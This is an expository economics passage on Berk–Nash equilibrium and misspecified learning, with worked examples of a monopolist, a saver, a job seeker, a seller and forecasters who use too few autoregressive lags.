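The second inequality holds because, under her own beliefs, information cannot make her worse off on average. It follows that $U(a)\geq U(a')$. If she chooses $a$ even though $a'$ might teach her something, $a$ must also be best for the current period. Patient people whose choices settle down therefore also reach a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

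Patience can still rule out some equilibria. Suppose a buyer expects the average good to be a burden to its owner. If she cares only about the present, she never makes an offer and never learns whether she is right. A patient buyer might make a few offers to find out. Without weak identification, patience can also prevent people from ever settling down. Esponda and Pouzo report a 2017 result by Drew Fudenberg, Gleb Romanyuk and Philipp Strack, in which forward-looking people keep changing their actions because they always see a benefit in experimenting, while short-sighted people in the same situation would settle.

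### A monopolist who cannot settle on a price

In Yaw Nyarko's example, a seller never settles on a price because no single price is an equilibrium. Esponda and Pouzo give him two possible prices, 2 and 10. He sells an average of 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high price. With no costs, his profit averages 68 at the low price and 20 at the high price, so he should always charge 2.

He believes that sales at price $p$ are normally distributed around an average of $\alpha-\beta p$, with a variance of one. The line $42-4p$ passes through both true averages, but he considers only intercepts $\alpha$ from 33 to 40 and slopes $\beta$ from 3 to 3.5. He is therefore sure that customers are less sensitive to price than they really are.

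If he always charges 2, the best-fitting line must predict sales of 34 at that price. The only such line he allows has an intercept of 40 and a slope of 3. It also predicts sales of 10 at the high price, which would bring in 100, so he wants to switch. If he always charges 10, every line he allows that predicts sales of 2 at that price fits equally well. These lines have slopes $\beta$ from 3.1 to 3.5 and intercepts of $2+10\beta$, and all of them predict much higher revenue at the low price.

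| Price he keeps charging | Revenue he expects at 2 | Revenue he expects at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68 | 100 |
| 10 | 53.6 to 60 | 20 |
| True average revenue | 68 | 20 |

Charging either price makes the other look better, so neither is an equilibrium, and by the convergence theorem he can never settle on either. Nyarko showed that with a correctly specified model, his price would converge to the best price.

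He can, however, charge the two prices in steady proportions. Let $\sigma$ now be the share of periods in which he charges 10. The measure of fit becomes

$$K=\tfrac12(1-\sigma)\,(34-\alpha+2\beta)^2+\tfrac12\,\sigma\,(2-\alpha+10\beta)^2 .$$

For him to use both prices in equilibrium, they must seem equally profitable. This requires $2(\alpha-2\beta)=10(\alpha-10\beta)$, or $\alpha=12\beta$. When $\sigma$ is small, the best-fitting intercept is the highest he allows, 40. The best-fitting slope then satisfies

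$$2(1-\sigma)(2\beta-6)+10\sigma(10\beta-38)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \beta=\frac{3+92\sigma}{1+24\sigma}.$$

With an intercept of 40, the two prices seem equally profitable if the slope is $10/3$. Setting $\beta$ to this value gives $9+276\sigma=10+240\sigma$, so $\sigma=1/36$. If he charges 10 more often than this, he learns that customers are sensitive to price and prefers 2, and if he charges it less often, he prefers 10, so no other share is an equilibrium.

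The share is so small because one period at the high price affects the estimated slope as much as 35 periods at the low price. At the equilibrium belief, he expects to sell $33\tfrac13$ units at a price of 2 but sells 34, an error of $\tfrac23$ of a unit. At a price of 10, he expects to sell $6\tfrac23$ units but sells 2, an error of $4\tfrac23$ units in the opposite direction. The condition for the best slope weights each error by the price, so a period at the low price contributes $2\times\tfrac23=\tfrac43$ and a period at the high price contributes $10\times4\tfrac23=46\tfrac23$.

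If random variation in sales is small, he will charge 2 for about 35 periods while his estimate of the slope gradually falls. When the high price eventually looks worth trying, he charges it once, sells far less than he expected, raises his estimate and goes back to 2. His average revenue is $66\tfrac23$ instead of 68, a loss of only 2 per cent.

He expects revenue of $66\tfrac23$ at either price, which is also correct on average, because the best-fitting slope makes his errors about revenue cancel out over time. He is still wrong about each price separately. If his sales varied as little as he believes, a shortfall of $4\tfrac23$ units would be extremely rare, but he sees one about every 36 periods. In the theory, he cannot conclude that his model is wrong. This makes him less realistic than the buyer, whose data match her expectations.

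### Tracking long-run frequencies

The calculation identifies the only steady share, but does not show that the monopolist reaches it. Esponda and colleagues developed a method for such questions, which follows the shares of past actions instead of the actions themselves. If $\sigma_t$ is the share of the first $t$ periods in which he charged 10, then

$$\sigma_{t+1}=\sigma_t+\frac{1}{t+1}\,(x_{t+1}-\sigma_t),$$

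where $x_{t+1}$ is 1 if he charges 10 in the next period and 0 if he charges 2. His next price depends on his belief, which in principle depends on his whole history. Esponda and colleagues proved that after enough periods, his belief is concentrated on parameter values that fit almost as well as possible given $\sigma_t$. This is true even if the share never settles. We can therefore predict his next price from the share alone, unless the two prices seem almost equally good.

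Each new period changes the share by less than the one before, so its path comes to look like a smooth curve. A differential equation would give this curve one direction of movement at every point, but at $1/36$ the monopolist is indifferent and might charge either price. A *differential inclusion* allows a set of directions at such points. Below $1/36$ the share must rise, above it the share must fall, and at $1/36$ it may move either way or stay where it is.

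Suppose he charged the high price in 50 of his first 100 periods. That share is far above $1/36$, so he will now charge 2 until it has fallen to $1/36$, which happens around period 1,800. The share changes more slowly over time because each new period is averaged with all the earlier ones. The natural time scale for this process is therefore the logarithm of the number of periods.

After enough periods, the actual path stays close to some solution of the inclusion over any fixed stretch of this slower time. This alone does not guarantee convergence, because small deviations could add up over many stretches. The path does converge if every solution gets close to the equilibrium within a common time limit and then stays close. The monopolist's problem meets this condition, so his share of high prices converges to $1/36$ with probability one, although his price never settles.

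### Which equilibria are stable

Another example from Esponda and colleagues shows that some equilibria attract behaviour and others repel it. An agent can act or do nothing. The outcome averages 1 if she acts and 0 if she does not, but she believes her choice does not affect it. Her estimate of the average is therefore close to the share of periods in which she has acted. Suppose she wants to act only if this estimate is between one third and two thirds.

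If her estimate is below one third, she does nothing and it falls towards zero. If it is between one third and two thirds, she acts and it rises. If it is above two thirds, she stops and it falls. There are three equilibrium estimates: zero, one third and two thirds. Her estimate can end up at zero or two thirds, depending on her starting belief and early luck, but it moves away from one third on both sides. Esponda and colleagues prove that beliefs converge to a repelling equilibrium like this one with probability zero.

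An action is *strongly stable* if a person will settle on it with a probability as close to one as we like, provided her initial belief is close enough to the beliefs that best fit the data from the action. Fudenberg, Giacomo Lanzani and Strack proved in 2021 that an action is strongly stable if and only if it is a *uniformly strict* equilibrium, meaning that it is the only optimal action under every belief that best fits the data it produces. The result, which Esponda and Pouzo set out in their survey, holds whether or not the person is patient.

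When she takes a uniformly strict action, the data keep her belief in the region where that action is clearly best. A run of bad luck may push her belief out, but this is unlikely if it starts close enough. The test requires every best-fitting belief to favour the action because, when several fit equally well, the data don't stop her belief from moving towards one that would make her switch. The proof covers finite sets of actions and outcomes.

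The buyer's equilibrium passes the test if she makes offers in steps of a tenth. Data from an offer of 0.2 lead her to a single belief, that the average value is 0.4, and the table of her expected profits shows that 0.2 is then strictly better than any other offer. Her situation also reinforces itself, because higher offers bring better goods, which justify higher offers. Esponda and colleagues prove that in one-parameter problems of this kind, behaviour settles on a single action with probability one, as long as every equilibrium with a single action is strict. With steps of a tenth, 0.2 is the buyer's only such equilibrium. For the monopolist, by contrast, using either price makes it less attractive, and his behaviour never settles.

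With three actions, even the long-run share of periods spent on each action may never settle. In another of their examples, the agent again overlooks the effect of her actions. Taking mostly the first action makes the second look best, taking mostly the second makes the third look best, and taking mostly the third makes the first look best. The only equilibrium gives each action a third of the periods, but shares that start near it move away. The shares cycle forever, so an economist who assumed that the agent was in equilibrium would be wrong at almost every date. Each cycle takes longer than the last because new data have more past data to outweigh.

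Analysing stability can also show that a tiny error has large effects. Mira Frick, Ryota Iijima and Yuhta Ishii (2023) studied a person who learns about her ability by making an effort, in a model that Esponda and Pouzo summarise. Suppose her ability is either 0.2 or 0.4, and her probability of success is her effort times her ability, plus 0.31 for luck. She thinks luck adds only 0.30. The surer she is of her ability, the less effort she makes, because she has less to learn.

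If her true ability is 0.2 and she makes an effort of 0.05, she succeeds 32 per cent of the time. Her model predicts 31 per cent for low ability and 32 per cent for high ability, so high ability fits better. Being certain of either ability level is an equilibrium, because she then makes no effort and learns nothing. But when she is nearly sure that her ability is low, she still makes a little effort, and the results favour high ability, so only the false certainty of high ability is stable. A smaller mistake about luck would lead to the same result. Her effort falls towards zero as she becomes sure, so any fixed mistake eventually outweighs what her effort reveals.

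### Several people learning at once

In a game, the definition applies the two conditions to each player. Every player has her own model, and the data she sees depend on everyone's actions. In the simplest version, players know how often others take each action, perhaps because they can see past play. They treat this behaviour as stable, although the others are learning too. Esponda and Pouzo point out that assuming stability is a second misspecification, which becomes harmless only if play settles down.

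A model that looks wrong may cause no error in equilibrium. Esponda and Pouzo show this with a version of Sargent's central bank example, in which a government sets inflation and dislikes both inflation and unemployment. Suppose that unemployment is 6 per cent minus half of any inflation the public did not expect. As in Sargent's account, the government overlooks the public's expectations. If the public expects 3 per cent inflation, the data fit the line "unemployment equals 7.5 minus half of inflation". To minimise the sum of the squares of inflation and unemployment along this line, the government chooses 3 per cent inflation. The public expected this, so unemployment stays at 6 per cent.

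A government that understood the role of expectations, but took them as given when setting policy, would make the same choice. As long as expectations are constant, the mistaken line correctly describes the effect of changing inflation, so the Berk–Nash and Nash equilibria coincide. Whether a model is misspecified in the relevant sense therefore depends on the other players' behaviour as well as the theory behind the model.

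## Biases from links left out of the model

The saver's investment affects both what she learns and her income next year. Economists call a problem like hers, in which choices affect later circumstances, a *Markov decision problem*. Esponda and Pouzo applied their extended version of Berk–Nash equilibrium to the saver, a job seeker and a seller, each of whom leaves a link out of her model.

### Choices that change the next state

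In each period the agent observes a *state* $s$, which sums up her circumstances, and takes an action $a$. The next state $s'$ then follows the probability law $Q(\cdot\mid s,a)$, and she receives a payoff $\pi(s,a,s')$. "Markov" means that the past affects the next state only through the current state and action. If she knew $Q$, the value $V(s)$ of being in state $s$ would solve the *Bellman equation*

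$$V(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}Q(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[\pi(s,a,s')+\delta V(s')\big],$$

where $\delta$, between 0 and 1, is the weight she puts on the next period. An agent with a misspecified model solves the same equation, but with the law she has learned in place of $Q$.

A parameter value may fit well in some states and badly in others, so what she learns depends on the circumstances she meets. Let $m(s,a)$ be the long-run share of periods in which the state is $s$ and she takes action $a$. The *weighted divergence* averages the misfit of each parameter value $\theta$ over these shares:

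$$K(m,\theta)=\sum_{s,a}m(s,a)\,KL\big(Q(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot\mid s,a)\big).$$

As before, in equilibrium her actions are optimal given a belief that minimises the divergence. The shares must now also stay the same from one period to the next, because her choices now affect how often she meets each state. For example, a saver who invests little will have a low income more often, so her record will contain more lean years.

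### How far the saver underestimates her return

Let $y$ be the saver's income, $x$ her investment and $z$ her urge to spend. She spends $y-x$, which gives her a payoff of $z\ln(y-x)$. Her next income $y'$ follows

$$\ln y'=\alpha+\beta\ln x+\gamma z+\text{noise},$$

where the noise is normal with a variance of one. Investing 1 per cent more raises her next income by $\beta$ per cent. The term $\gamma z$ is the link she overlooks: if $\gamma$ is positive, good business conditions come when her urge to spend is strong. She believes that $\gamma$ is zero and estimates $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from her record.

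To find her best plan, suppose she believes that the slope is $b$. An extra 1 per cent of income lets her spend and invest 1 per cent more. The spending is worth $z$ to her now, and the investment raises her next income by $b$ per cent. If $h_z$ is the value of a proportional rise in income, then $h_z=z+\delta b\bar h$, where $\bar h$ is the average of $h_z$ over the urges she may have next year. Taking averages on both sides gives $\bar h=\bar z/(1-\delta b)$, where $\bar z$ is her average urge. At the best choice, another dollar is worth the same whether she spends it or invests it, so $z/(y-x)=\delta b\bar h/x$. The share of income she invests is therefore

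$$\frac{x}{y}=\frac{\delta b\,\bar z}{(1-\delta b)\,z+\delta b\,\bar z}.$$

She invests a smaller share when her urge is stronger and a larger share when she believes the slope is higher. The link $\gamma$ does not appear in the formula because good conditions multiply her income by the same factor however much she invests. A saver who knew about the link would use the same formula with the true $\beta$, so the error in her saving comes entirely from her estimate of the slope.

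Because she believes the noise is normal, her best-fitting slope is the least-squares slope, and the formula for omitted-variable bias gives

$$b=\beta+\gamma\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z,\ln x)}{\mathrm{Var}(\ln x)}=\beta+\gamma\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z,\ln(x/y))}{\mathrm{Var}(\ln(x/y))+\mathrm{Var}(\ln y)}.$$

The second form holds because her current income is unrelated to her current urge. The covariance is negative because she invests a smaller share when $z$ is high. If $\gamma$ is positive, she underestimates the slope.

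The slope she estimates depends on the shares she invests, which in turn depend on the slope she believes in. Suppose that $\delta=0.9$, $\beta=0.6$ and $\gamma=1$, and that her urge is equally likely to be 1 or 2. If she started with the optimal shares, her record would give a slope of about 0.558. She would then invest less, cutting proportionally more when her urge is strong. Her investment would follow her urge more closely, and her estimate would fall to about 0.554, where it would settle.

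| Case | Slope she believes in | Share invested, weak urge | Share invested, strong urge |
|---|---|---|---|
| She knows the truth | 0.600 | 64% | 47% |
| She overlooks $\gamma=1$ | 0.554 | 60% | 43% |
| She overlooks $\gamma=-1$ | 0.634 | 67% | 50% |

Reversing the link reverses the bias and makes it about a quarter smaller. When $\gamma$ is negative, she invests most when conditions are good, so her income varies more from year to year. This gives her more variation in investment from which to estimate the slope. Her optimism also makes her shares vary less with her urge.

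With $\gamma=1$, her typical long-run income is about 11 per cent below an informed saver's. Yet about 0.7 per cent more spending each year would compensate her for the mistake, because she spends now what she fails to invest. A bias can therefore greatly change the quantities that economists measure with little effect on the person's welfare.

Esponda and Pouzo point out another equilibrium, in which the saver believes that investment is useless and never invests, so she has no data that could correct her. This equilibrium disappears if she sometimes invests even a little, because she then sees that income responds.

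### A job seeker who settles for too little

The job seeker starts each period with or without a wage offer. If she has one, she decides whether to accept it. If she works, she may lose the job at the end of the period. If she is out of work at that point, she may receive a new offer, which she considers in the next period. The chance of losing a job and the chance of receiving an offer both depend on the state of the economy, which varies independently from period to period. She knows how wages vary and how often people lose their jobs, but she believes that the chance of an offer is the same in every period, so she overlooks that employers dismiss more people when offers are scarce.

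Suppose that good and bad times are equally likely. In bad times, a worker loses her job with probability 0.2, and an unemployed worker receives an offer with probability 0.2. In good times, these probabilities are 0.05 and 0.6. The average offer rate is therefore 0.40. But in 100 bad and 100 good periods of work, she loses her job 20 times in bad times and 5 times in good times. She gets a new offer immediately after 4 of the 20 losses in bad times and 3 of the 5 in good times, so the offer rate just after a job loss is only 7/25, or 0.28.

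She learns about offers only when she is out of work. If she began the period without a job or turned one down, the economy is as likely to be good as bad, and she sees offers at the average rate. If she has just lost a job, she sees them at the lower rate. She pools the two kinds of observation, so if a share $r$ of them follow dismissals, her estimate is

$$\theta=0.40\,(1-r)+0.28\,r.$$

Her best plan is to accept any wage above some threshold, her *reservation wage* $w$. At the threshold, the wage she gives up by rejecting an offer equals what she expects to gain by waiting:

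$$w=\frac{\delta\,C\,G(w)}{1-\delta(1-\bar d)}.$$

Here $\bar d$ is the average dismissal rate, and $G(w)$ is the average amount by which a new offer exceeds $w$, counting the excess as zero when the offer is below $w$. The denominator accounts for a better job continuing to pay until she loses it. $C$ is how much rejecting the offer raises her chance of having a new one next period.

An informed job seeker calculates that she will receive a new offer with probability 0.40 if she rejects. If she accepts, she will receive one only if she loses the job and an offer follows, which has a probability of 0.035. The difference, $C$, is therefore 0.365. The misspecified job seeker thinks that $C=\theta(1-\bar d)=0.875\,\theta$. Even if she had the average offer rate right, she would arrive at 0.35, because she doesn't realise that people who lose a job usually have to search at a bad time. Her low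 estimate of $\theta$ reduces the figure further. Both errors make waiting look less attractive, so she accepts wages that are too low.

If wages are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and $\delta=0.95$, her estimate of the offer rate settles at about 0.37. She accepts any wage above 0.367, whereas an informed job seeker would accept only wages above 0.387. About a third of the difference comes from ignoring the poor prospects after a dismissal, and the rest from her low estimate. She earns only about 0.3 per cent less in the long run, because she spends slightly more of her time in work.

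Her choices also affect her estimate. The lower the wages she accepts, the more time she spends employed, and the more of her observations follow a dismissal. That makes her more pessimistic, which lowers her reservation wage further. But the effect is limited, since even a person who accepted every offer would put the offer rate at about 0.36, while one who rejected every offer would learn the correct average of 0.40.

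If dismissals were more common when offers were plentiful, both errors would change sign and she would hold out for too high a wage. Esponda and Pouzo suggest that the example also fits an entrepreneur whose projects tend to fail when funding for new ones is hard to find. The entrepreneur would accept projects with returns that are too low.

### A seller who overlooks repeat demand

A seller offers one unit each period, at either a low or a high price. A sale makes another sale more likely in the next period, perhaps because customers tell their friends. The seller overlooks this link and tries to find the single price that earns the most on average. Suppose the chances of a sale are as follows.

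| Last period | At the low price | At the high price |
|---|---|---|
| No sale | 50% | 20% |
| Sale | 80% | 70% |

Suppose there are two markets, both with a low price of \$8. The high price is \$10 in the first and \$13 in the second, but the chances of a sale are the same in both. However patient the seller is, the best plan in either market is to charge the low price after a period without a sale and the high price after a sale.

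Suppose she occasionally tries each price, whatever happened in the last period, so she has data on both. In the first market, if she nearly always charges \$8, she sells in about 71 per cent of periods and earns \$5.71 on average. When she tries \$10, she sells 56 per cent of the time and earns \$5.57 on average, so she stays with \$8. But some of those trials came after periods without a sale, when \$10 does badly. After a sale, \$10 would earn \$7 on average, against \$6.40 for \$8. Because she overlooks the effect of the last period's result, she charges too little after a sale.

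In the second market, the same trials would earn \$7.24, so she moves to the high price. Once she charges \$13 nearly all the time, sales fall to 40 per cent of periods and she earns \$5.20. Her trials of the low price now succeed 62 per cent of the time and earn \$4.96, so she stays with \$13. This price is too high, because if she charged \$8 in every period, she would sell 71 per cent of the time and earn \$5.71. She cannot learn this from a single trial, because much of the benefit of a low price comes from the sales that follow.

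| High price | What she does | Her average revenue | Average revenue from the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$10 | Always charges \$8 | \$5.71 | \$5.88 |
| \$11 | Charges each price about half the time | \$5.39 | \$6.31 |
| \$13 | Always charges \$13 | \$5.20 | \$7.19 |

At \$11, charging either price makes the other look more profitable, as it did for Nyarko's monopolist. Charging the high price more often leaves fewer periods that follow a sale, which are when the high price does well. The two prices look equally profitable only if she charges the high one about 51 per cent of the time.

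A seller who ignores the future benefits of a sale may charge too much or too little, depending on the prices and sale rates. Charging too much is the error one might expect. Esponda and Pouzo describe charging too little as more surprising, and it arises because she also overlooks when the high price works best.

### When learning leads to these steady states

The earlier argument that patient people can settle only on a Berk–Nash equilibrium relied on information never being harmful on average. That argument can fail when an action leads to a new state that is itself informative.

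A version of an example by Esponda and Pouzo shows why. An investor thinks a product will sell in either the north or the south, with equal probability. She can take 67 cents for certain, or bet on one region and win a dollar if she is right. She can also pay 33 cents for a licence she will receive next year. The licence pays \$3 if the product sells in the region it covers, but she knows it will always cover the region where the product does not sell. Next year she can still take 67 cents instead of using the licence.

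Suppose $\delta=0.9$. If she expected to keep her present belief for ever, she would give the licence an even chance of paying \$3 whichever region it covered, and would value the whole plan at about \$1.02. In fact, she knows she will learn from the licence that it is worthless, so the plan is worth only 27 cents to her. She sensibly takes the 67 cents, learns nothing and has no reason to change her mind. But this is not a Berk–Nash equilibrium, because the definition compares actions as if her belief would never change, and on that comparison buying the licence is better.

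Her model is correct, so misspecification does not cause the problem. In the 2021 version of their paper, Esponda and Pouzo show that steady states are equilibria if any of three conditions holds: the agent believes that the current state does not affect the next one, the data single out one probability law whatever she does, or she visits every state in the steady state. They say that applications typically meet at least one of these conditions. The seller example meets the first. The job seeker example meets the second, as does the saver example if she invests something.

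The proofs assume a finite number of states and actions, but incomes and wages can take any value in a range. *On Existence of Berk-Nash Equilibria in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (Anderson, Duanmu and colleagues, 2022) extends the existence result to such problems, but only partly extends the convergence result, which is harder. The calculations above are therefore stronger evidence of where the saver's and the job seeker's beliefs could settle than that their beliefs will settle there.

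### How the bias changes with the environment

An economist who knows which link an agent overlooks can calculate the direction and size of the agent's error, and how both change with the environment.

The saver's equation for $b$, like most dynamic problems, has no explicit solution. *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (Ghosh, 2025) studies predictions that do not require one. Ghosh considers changes that lead an agent to choose higher actions at any given belief, such as a saver becoming more patient. His main theorem gives conditions under which such a change raises the best-fitting parameter in equilibrium. If a higher parameter also leads the agent to choose higher actions, the two effects reinforce each other, and her actions and states tend to be higher too. If there are several equilibria, the result applies to the lowest and the highest.

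The conditions require that a higher state make a higher action more attractive, and that higher states and actions make high future states more likely. The data must also identify a single parameter value, and data from higher states and actions must favour higher parameter values.

Ghosh applies the theorem to the saver and concludes that a more patient saver will believe the return is higher. Strictly, the saver's problem does not meet the first condition, because a higher income makes investment more attractive but a stronger urge to spend makes it less so. A direct calculation still supports the conclusion in the numerical example. The saver's estimate of the slope is about 0.531 if $\delta=0.5$, 0.554 if $\delta=0.9$ and 0.559 if $\delta=0.98$. A patient saver pays less attention to her current urge, so her investment varies less with the conditions she overlooks. Her patience therefore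 changes the data from which she estimates the return, although the true return stays the same.

He also predicts that the saver will infer a higher return if her average urge to spend rises, but this depends on how it rises. If her two possible urges rise from 1 and 2 to 2 and 3, her estimate increases from 0.554 to about 0.574. If they double to 2 and 4, the average rises even more, but her estimate falls to about 0.539. Doubling the urges also doubles the variation in the conditions she overlooks, which outweighs the other effects.

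In their 2021 paper, Esponda and Pouzo replaced the seller example with a similar problem that has an explicit solution. A worker always succeeds with high effort, which costs her $c$. With low effort, she succeeds 20 per cent of the time after a failure and 80 per cent after a success, perhaps because success motivates her. A success is worth 1. She overlooks the effect of her last result and believes that low effort always has the same chance of success, which Ghosh interprets as her ability.

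If $c=0.4$, high effort earns her 0.6 for certain. If she thought low effort succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time, she would always choose it, failures would accumulate, and she would find that it succeeded only half the time. If she thought it succeeded less than 60 per cent of the time, she would always work hard. Her rare lapses would then follow successes, and 80 per cent of them would succeed. In equilibrium, she chooses low effort in 83 per cent of periods, and it succeeds exactly 60 per cent of the time.

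If the cost falls to 0.3, the success rate of low effort must rise to 70 per cent for her to remain indifferent between high and low effort. She makes a high effort more often, so more periods follow a success and low effort succeeds more often. She concludes that she is more able, although only the cost of effort has changed. At either cost, an informed worker would make a high effort after each failure and a low effort after each success.

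Ghosh also adapts an example of overconfidence that Paul Heidhues, Botond Kőszegi and Philipp Strack published in 2018. This agent's model is wrong about a fixed number, her own ability. Suppose her output is her ability plus $\varphi x-x^2/2$, where $x$ is her effort and the true value of $\varphi$ is 1. The best effort is therefore 1. She overrates her ability by 0.2 and never revises that belief, but she learns about $\varphi$. At an effort of 1, her output is 0.2 lower than she expected, so she concludes that $\varphi$ is 0.8 and reduces her effort to 0.8. Her output is still 0.2 lower than she would expect if $\varphi$ were 1. Because her effort is now lower, explaining that gap takes a lower $\varphi$, 0.75, and she cuts her effort again. Her effort eventually settles at about 0.72. If she overrated her ability by only 0.1, it would settle at about 0.89. Ghosh shows that more overconfidence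 also leads to less effort when the agent cares about the future.

Some errors in a model cause no bias in the quantity that matters. In one of Ghosh's examples, a forecaster estimates how strongly a variable depends on its previous value. She thinks the random shocks are normally distributed, but they come from a mixture of two normal distributions with different averages. If the shocks average zero overall, she still learns the correct strength of the dependence, because what her model leaves out is unrelated to the variable she uses to forecast.

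The same person's error can also change direction from period to period. In another example from the 2021 paper, a producer includes every relevant variable but is wrong about how her costs rise with output. Producing $x$ units costs $x^2$ on average, but she believes that each unit costs the same. Her revenue is $z\ln x$, where $z$ is equally likely to be 1 or 7. She observes $z$ before choosing $x$.

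If she believes that a unit costs $\theta$, she produces $z/\theta$ units. Her best-fitting $\theta$ is the average cost per unit over all periods, which settles at 2. She therefore produces 0.5 units when $z$ is 1 and 3.5 when it is 7, whereas the best amounts are about 0.71 and 1.87. She thinks that a little more production would cost 2 per unit at either output, but it would cost 1 at the low output and 7 at the high one. So she overestimates this cost and produces too little when demand is weak, which is half the time, and underestimates it and produces too much when demand is strong.

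## Biases from forecasting models that are too short

A forecaster who predicts a variable from too little of its own past can err in opposite directions depending on how far ahead she looks, just as the producer's error changed direction with the strength of demand.

An *autoregressive model* predicts a variable's next value from its most recent values, or *lags*. Economists call a model with $p$ lags an AR($p$) and write it as

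$$x_t=\phi_1x_{t-1}+\dots+\phi_px_{t-p}+\varepsilon_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the variable's distance from its long-run average and $\varepsilon_t$ is an unpredictable shock. A model with too few lags has the same fault as a regression that omits a relevant variable. The omitted variables are older values of the series itself.

### One lag where two are needed

Suppose that a firm's profits, measured from their long-run average, follow

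$$x_t=1.2\,x_{t-1}-0.4\,x_{t-2}+\varepsilon_t.$$

An analyst fits a model with one lag, omitting the profit two periods ago, which has an effect of $-0.4$. Her best-fitting coefficient $b$ describes how any two neighbouring periods move together, so when last period's profit is higher by one, the profit before it is higher by $b$ on average. The formula for omitted-variable bias then gives $b=1.2-0.4b$, so $b=1.2/1.4\approx0.857$.

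Suppose that profits have been at their average for some time and then jump by one. The analyst forecasts that each period the effect will shrink to 0.857 times its previous size.

| Periods after the shock | True expected effect | Effect the analyst expects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 1.04 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.29 |

Her forecasts are too low for the first three periods and too high after that. Her coefficient is right on average, because when profits are at 1, they were usually at about 0.86 the period before, and the true equation then predicts 0.857. But after a sudden jump from 0 to 1, profits rise further, to 1.2. If they had also been at 1 the period before, they would fall to 0.8. She forecasts 0.857 in both cases because she ignores the previous period's profits.

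Whether she overreacts or underreacts to the news therefore depends on what she uses the forecast for. Suppose she values a claim to all the firm's profits and gives each period's profit $\delta$ times the weight of the one before. The jump should raise her valuation by $1/(1-1.2\delta+0.4\delta^2)$, but she raises it by $1/(1-0.857\delta)$. If $\delta=0.95$, she adds 5.38 when she should add 4.52. If $\delta=0.5$, she adds 1.75 when she should add 2. Two investors with the same data and model but these different values of $\delta$ would make opposite mistakes. Under a theory that assumes overreaction, such as diagnostic expectations, both would overreact.

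This analyst could easily find her mistake. The error variance of her one-period forecasts is 19 per cent larger than it would be with a second lag, and the usual statistical criteria would on average favour the second lag after fewer than 20 observations. An analyst is more likely to keep using a short model if many older values matter but each matters only a little.

### Natural expectations

Many economic series seem to be of this kind. In *Natural Expectations and Macroeconomic Fluctuations* (2010), Fuster, Laibson and Mendel estimated how US output, unemployment, business profits and stock returns respond to a shock. In their more flexible estimates, the responses were hump-shaped, growing for a while and then partly reversing. They proposed that people notice the early growth but miss much of the reversal.

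In their account, a person forms an intuitive forecast by regressing each quarter's growth on the previous quarter's. *Natural expectations* are a weighted average of this forecast and the rational one. If the true process is $x_{t+1}=\alpha x_t+\beta x_{t-1}+\text{noise}$, the coefficient in the growth regression is $(\alpha-\beta-1)/2$, which is 0.2 at their values of $\alpha=1.16$ and $\beta=-0.24$. One quarter after a shock of size one, the intuitive forecast is 1.20 and the true expected effect is 1.16, so the two are hard to tell apart. After twelve quarters, the intuitive forecast is 1.25, but the true effect has fallen to 0.36. A person who weights the two forecasts equally would expect about 0.80.

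The regression in this example models changes in the series, so it does not predict that the level will return to its average. But the analyst who fitted one lag to the level of profits still expected the shock to fade. The choice between levels and growth rates can therefore matter as much as the number of lags.

The tendency to extrapolate depends on the data. If the series were a random walk, past growth would not help predict future growth, so the coefficient would be zero and the intuitive forecast would be correct.

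Fuster, Hebert and Laibson (2011), in *Natural Expectations, Macroeconomic Dynamics, and Asset Pricing*, dropped the weighted average and let people rely entirely on a short model. They give statistical reasons, such as the risk of fitting noise, but consider the psychological reasons far more important. Short models are easier to understand, explain and revise. People also tend to treat a small sample as typical of the whole and to give too much weight to recent events, which come to mind easily. If people suspect the economy has changed, they may sensibly discard old data, which leaves them with less evidence about slow reversals.

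### How a slow reversal escapes notice

Even a careful statistician may choose a model that is too short. Adding parameters always improves a model's fit to past data, but some of the improvement is luck. Two common criteria therefore charge a penalty for each parameter:

$$\text{AIC}=\ln\hat\sigma^2+\frac{2k}{T},\qquad \text{BIC}=\ln\hat\sigma^2+\frac{k\ln T}{T}.$$

Here $\hat\sigma^2$ is the estimated variance of the one-period forecast errors, $k$ is the number of parameters and $T$ is the number of observations. The statistician picks the model with the lowest score. AIC stands for Akaike information criterion and BIC for Bayesian information criterion. AICc is AIC corrected for small samples.

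Fuster and colleagues simulated a series in which the effect of a shock of 1 grows to 1.25 over two quarters. It then falls by 0.02 to 0.06 a quarter for the next 14 quarters and stays at 0.5, which is the shock's long-run persistence. They drew 100 samples of 255 quarters, about as long as the US record. For each sample they compared autoregressive models, which predict growth from up to 25 lags of past growth, and several moving-average models, which predict it from past shocks. The true process was a moving average with 16 lags.

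A statistician using AICc would have chosen an autoregressive model with one, two or three lags in 60 of the 100 samples, and one using BIC would have done so in all 100. The models chosen by AICc implied an average persistence of 1.02, about twice the true value. Under BIC, the estimate was never below 1. With 1,255 quarters of data, or more than three centuries, the statistician using AICc would have found the true form in 75 per cent of samples, and the average persistence fell to 0.53.

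The reversal is hard to find because it hardly affects next quarter's forecast. Compared with the best two-lag model, the true process reduces the variance of one-quarter errors by less than 3 per cent, yet it needs 14 more parameters. With 255 observations, the longer model is selected only if it reduces the estimated variance by about 11 per cent under AICc, or 26 per cent under BIC. The extra parameters add roughly 5 percentage points to the apparent improvement by fitting noise, but that is still not enough. With 1,255 observations, the required reduction falls to about 2 per cent under AICc but only to nearly 8 per cent under BIC, so forecasters who use BIC would usually still choose a short model.

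The length of the record matters only for the choice of model. More data does not help a forecaster who has settled on two lags, because the best-fitting two-lag model has a long-run persistence of about 1.35. Each extra year of data would make her more confident that shocks grow and last for ever.

Even the short samples contain evidence of a reversal. When Fuster and colleagues fitted the true form to 255 quarters, the estimated persistence averaged 0.56. A statistician who cared mainly about the distant future would therefore do better to ignore AICc and BIC, which favour accurate forecasts of the next quarter. Fuster and colleagues also tried series with simpler humps. AICc then often selected models with roughly the right persistence, while BIC still usually selected models with five coefficients or fewer.

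### Stock prices when investors use too few lags

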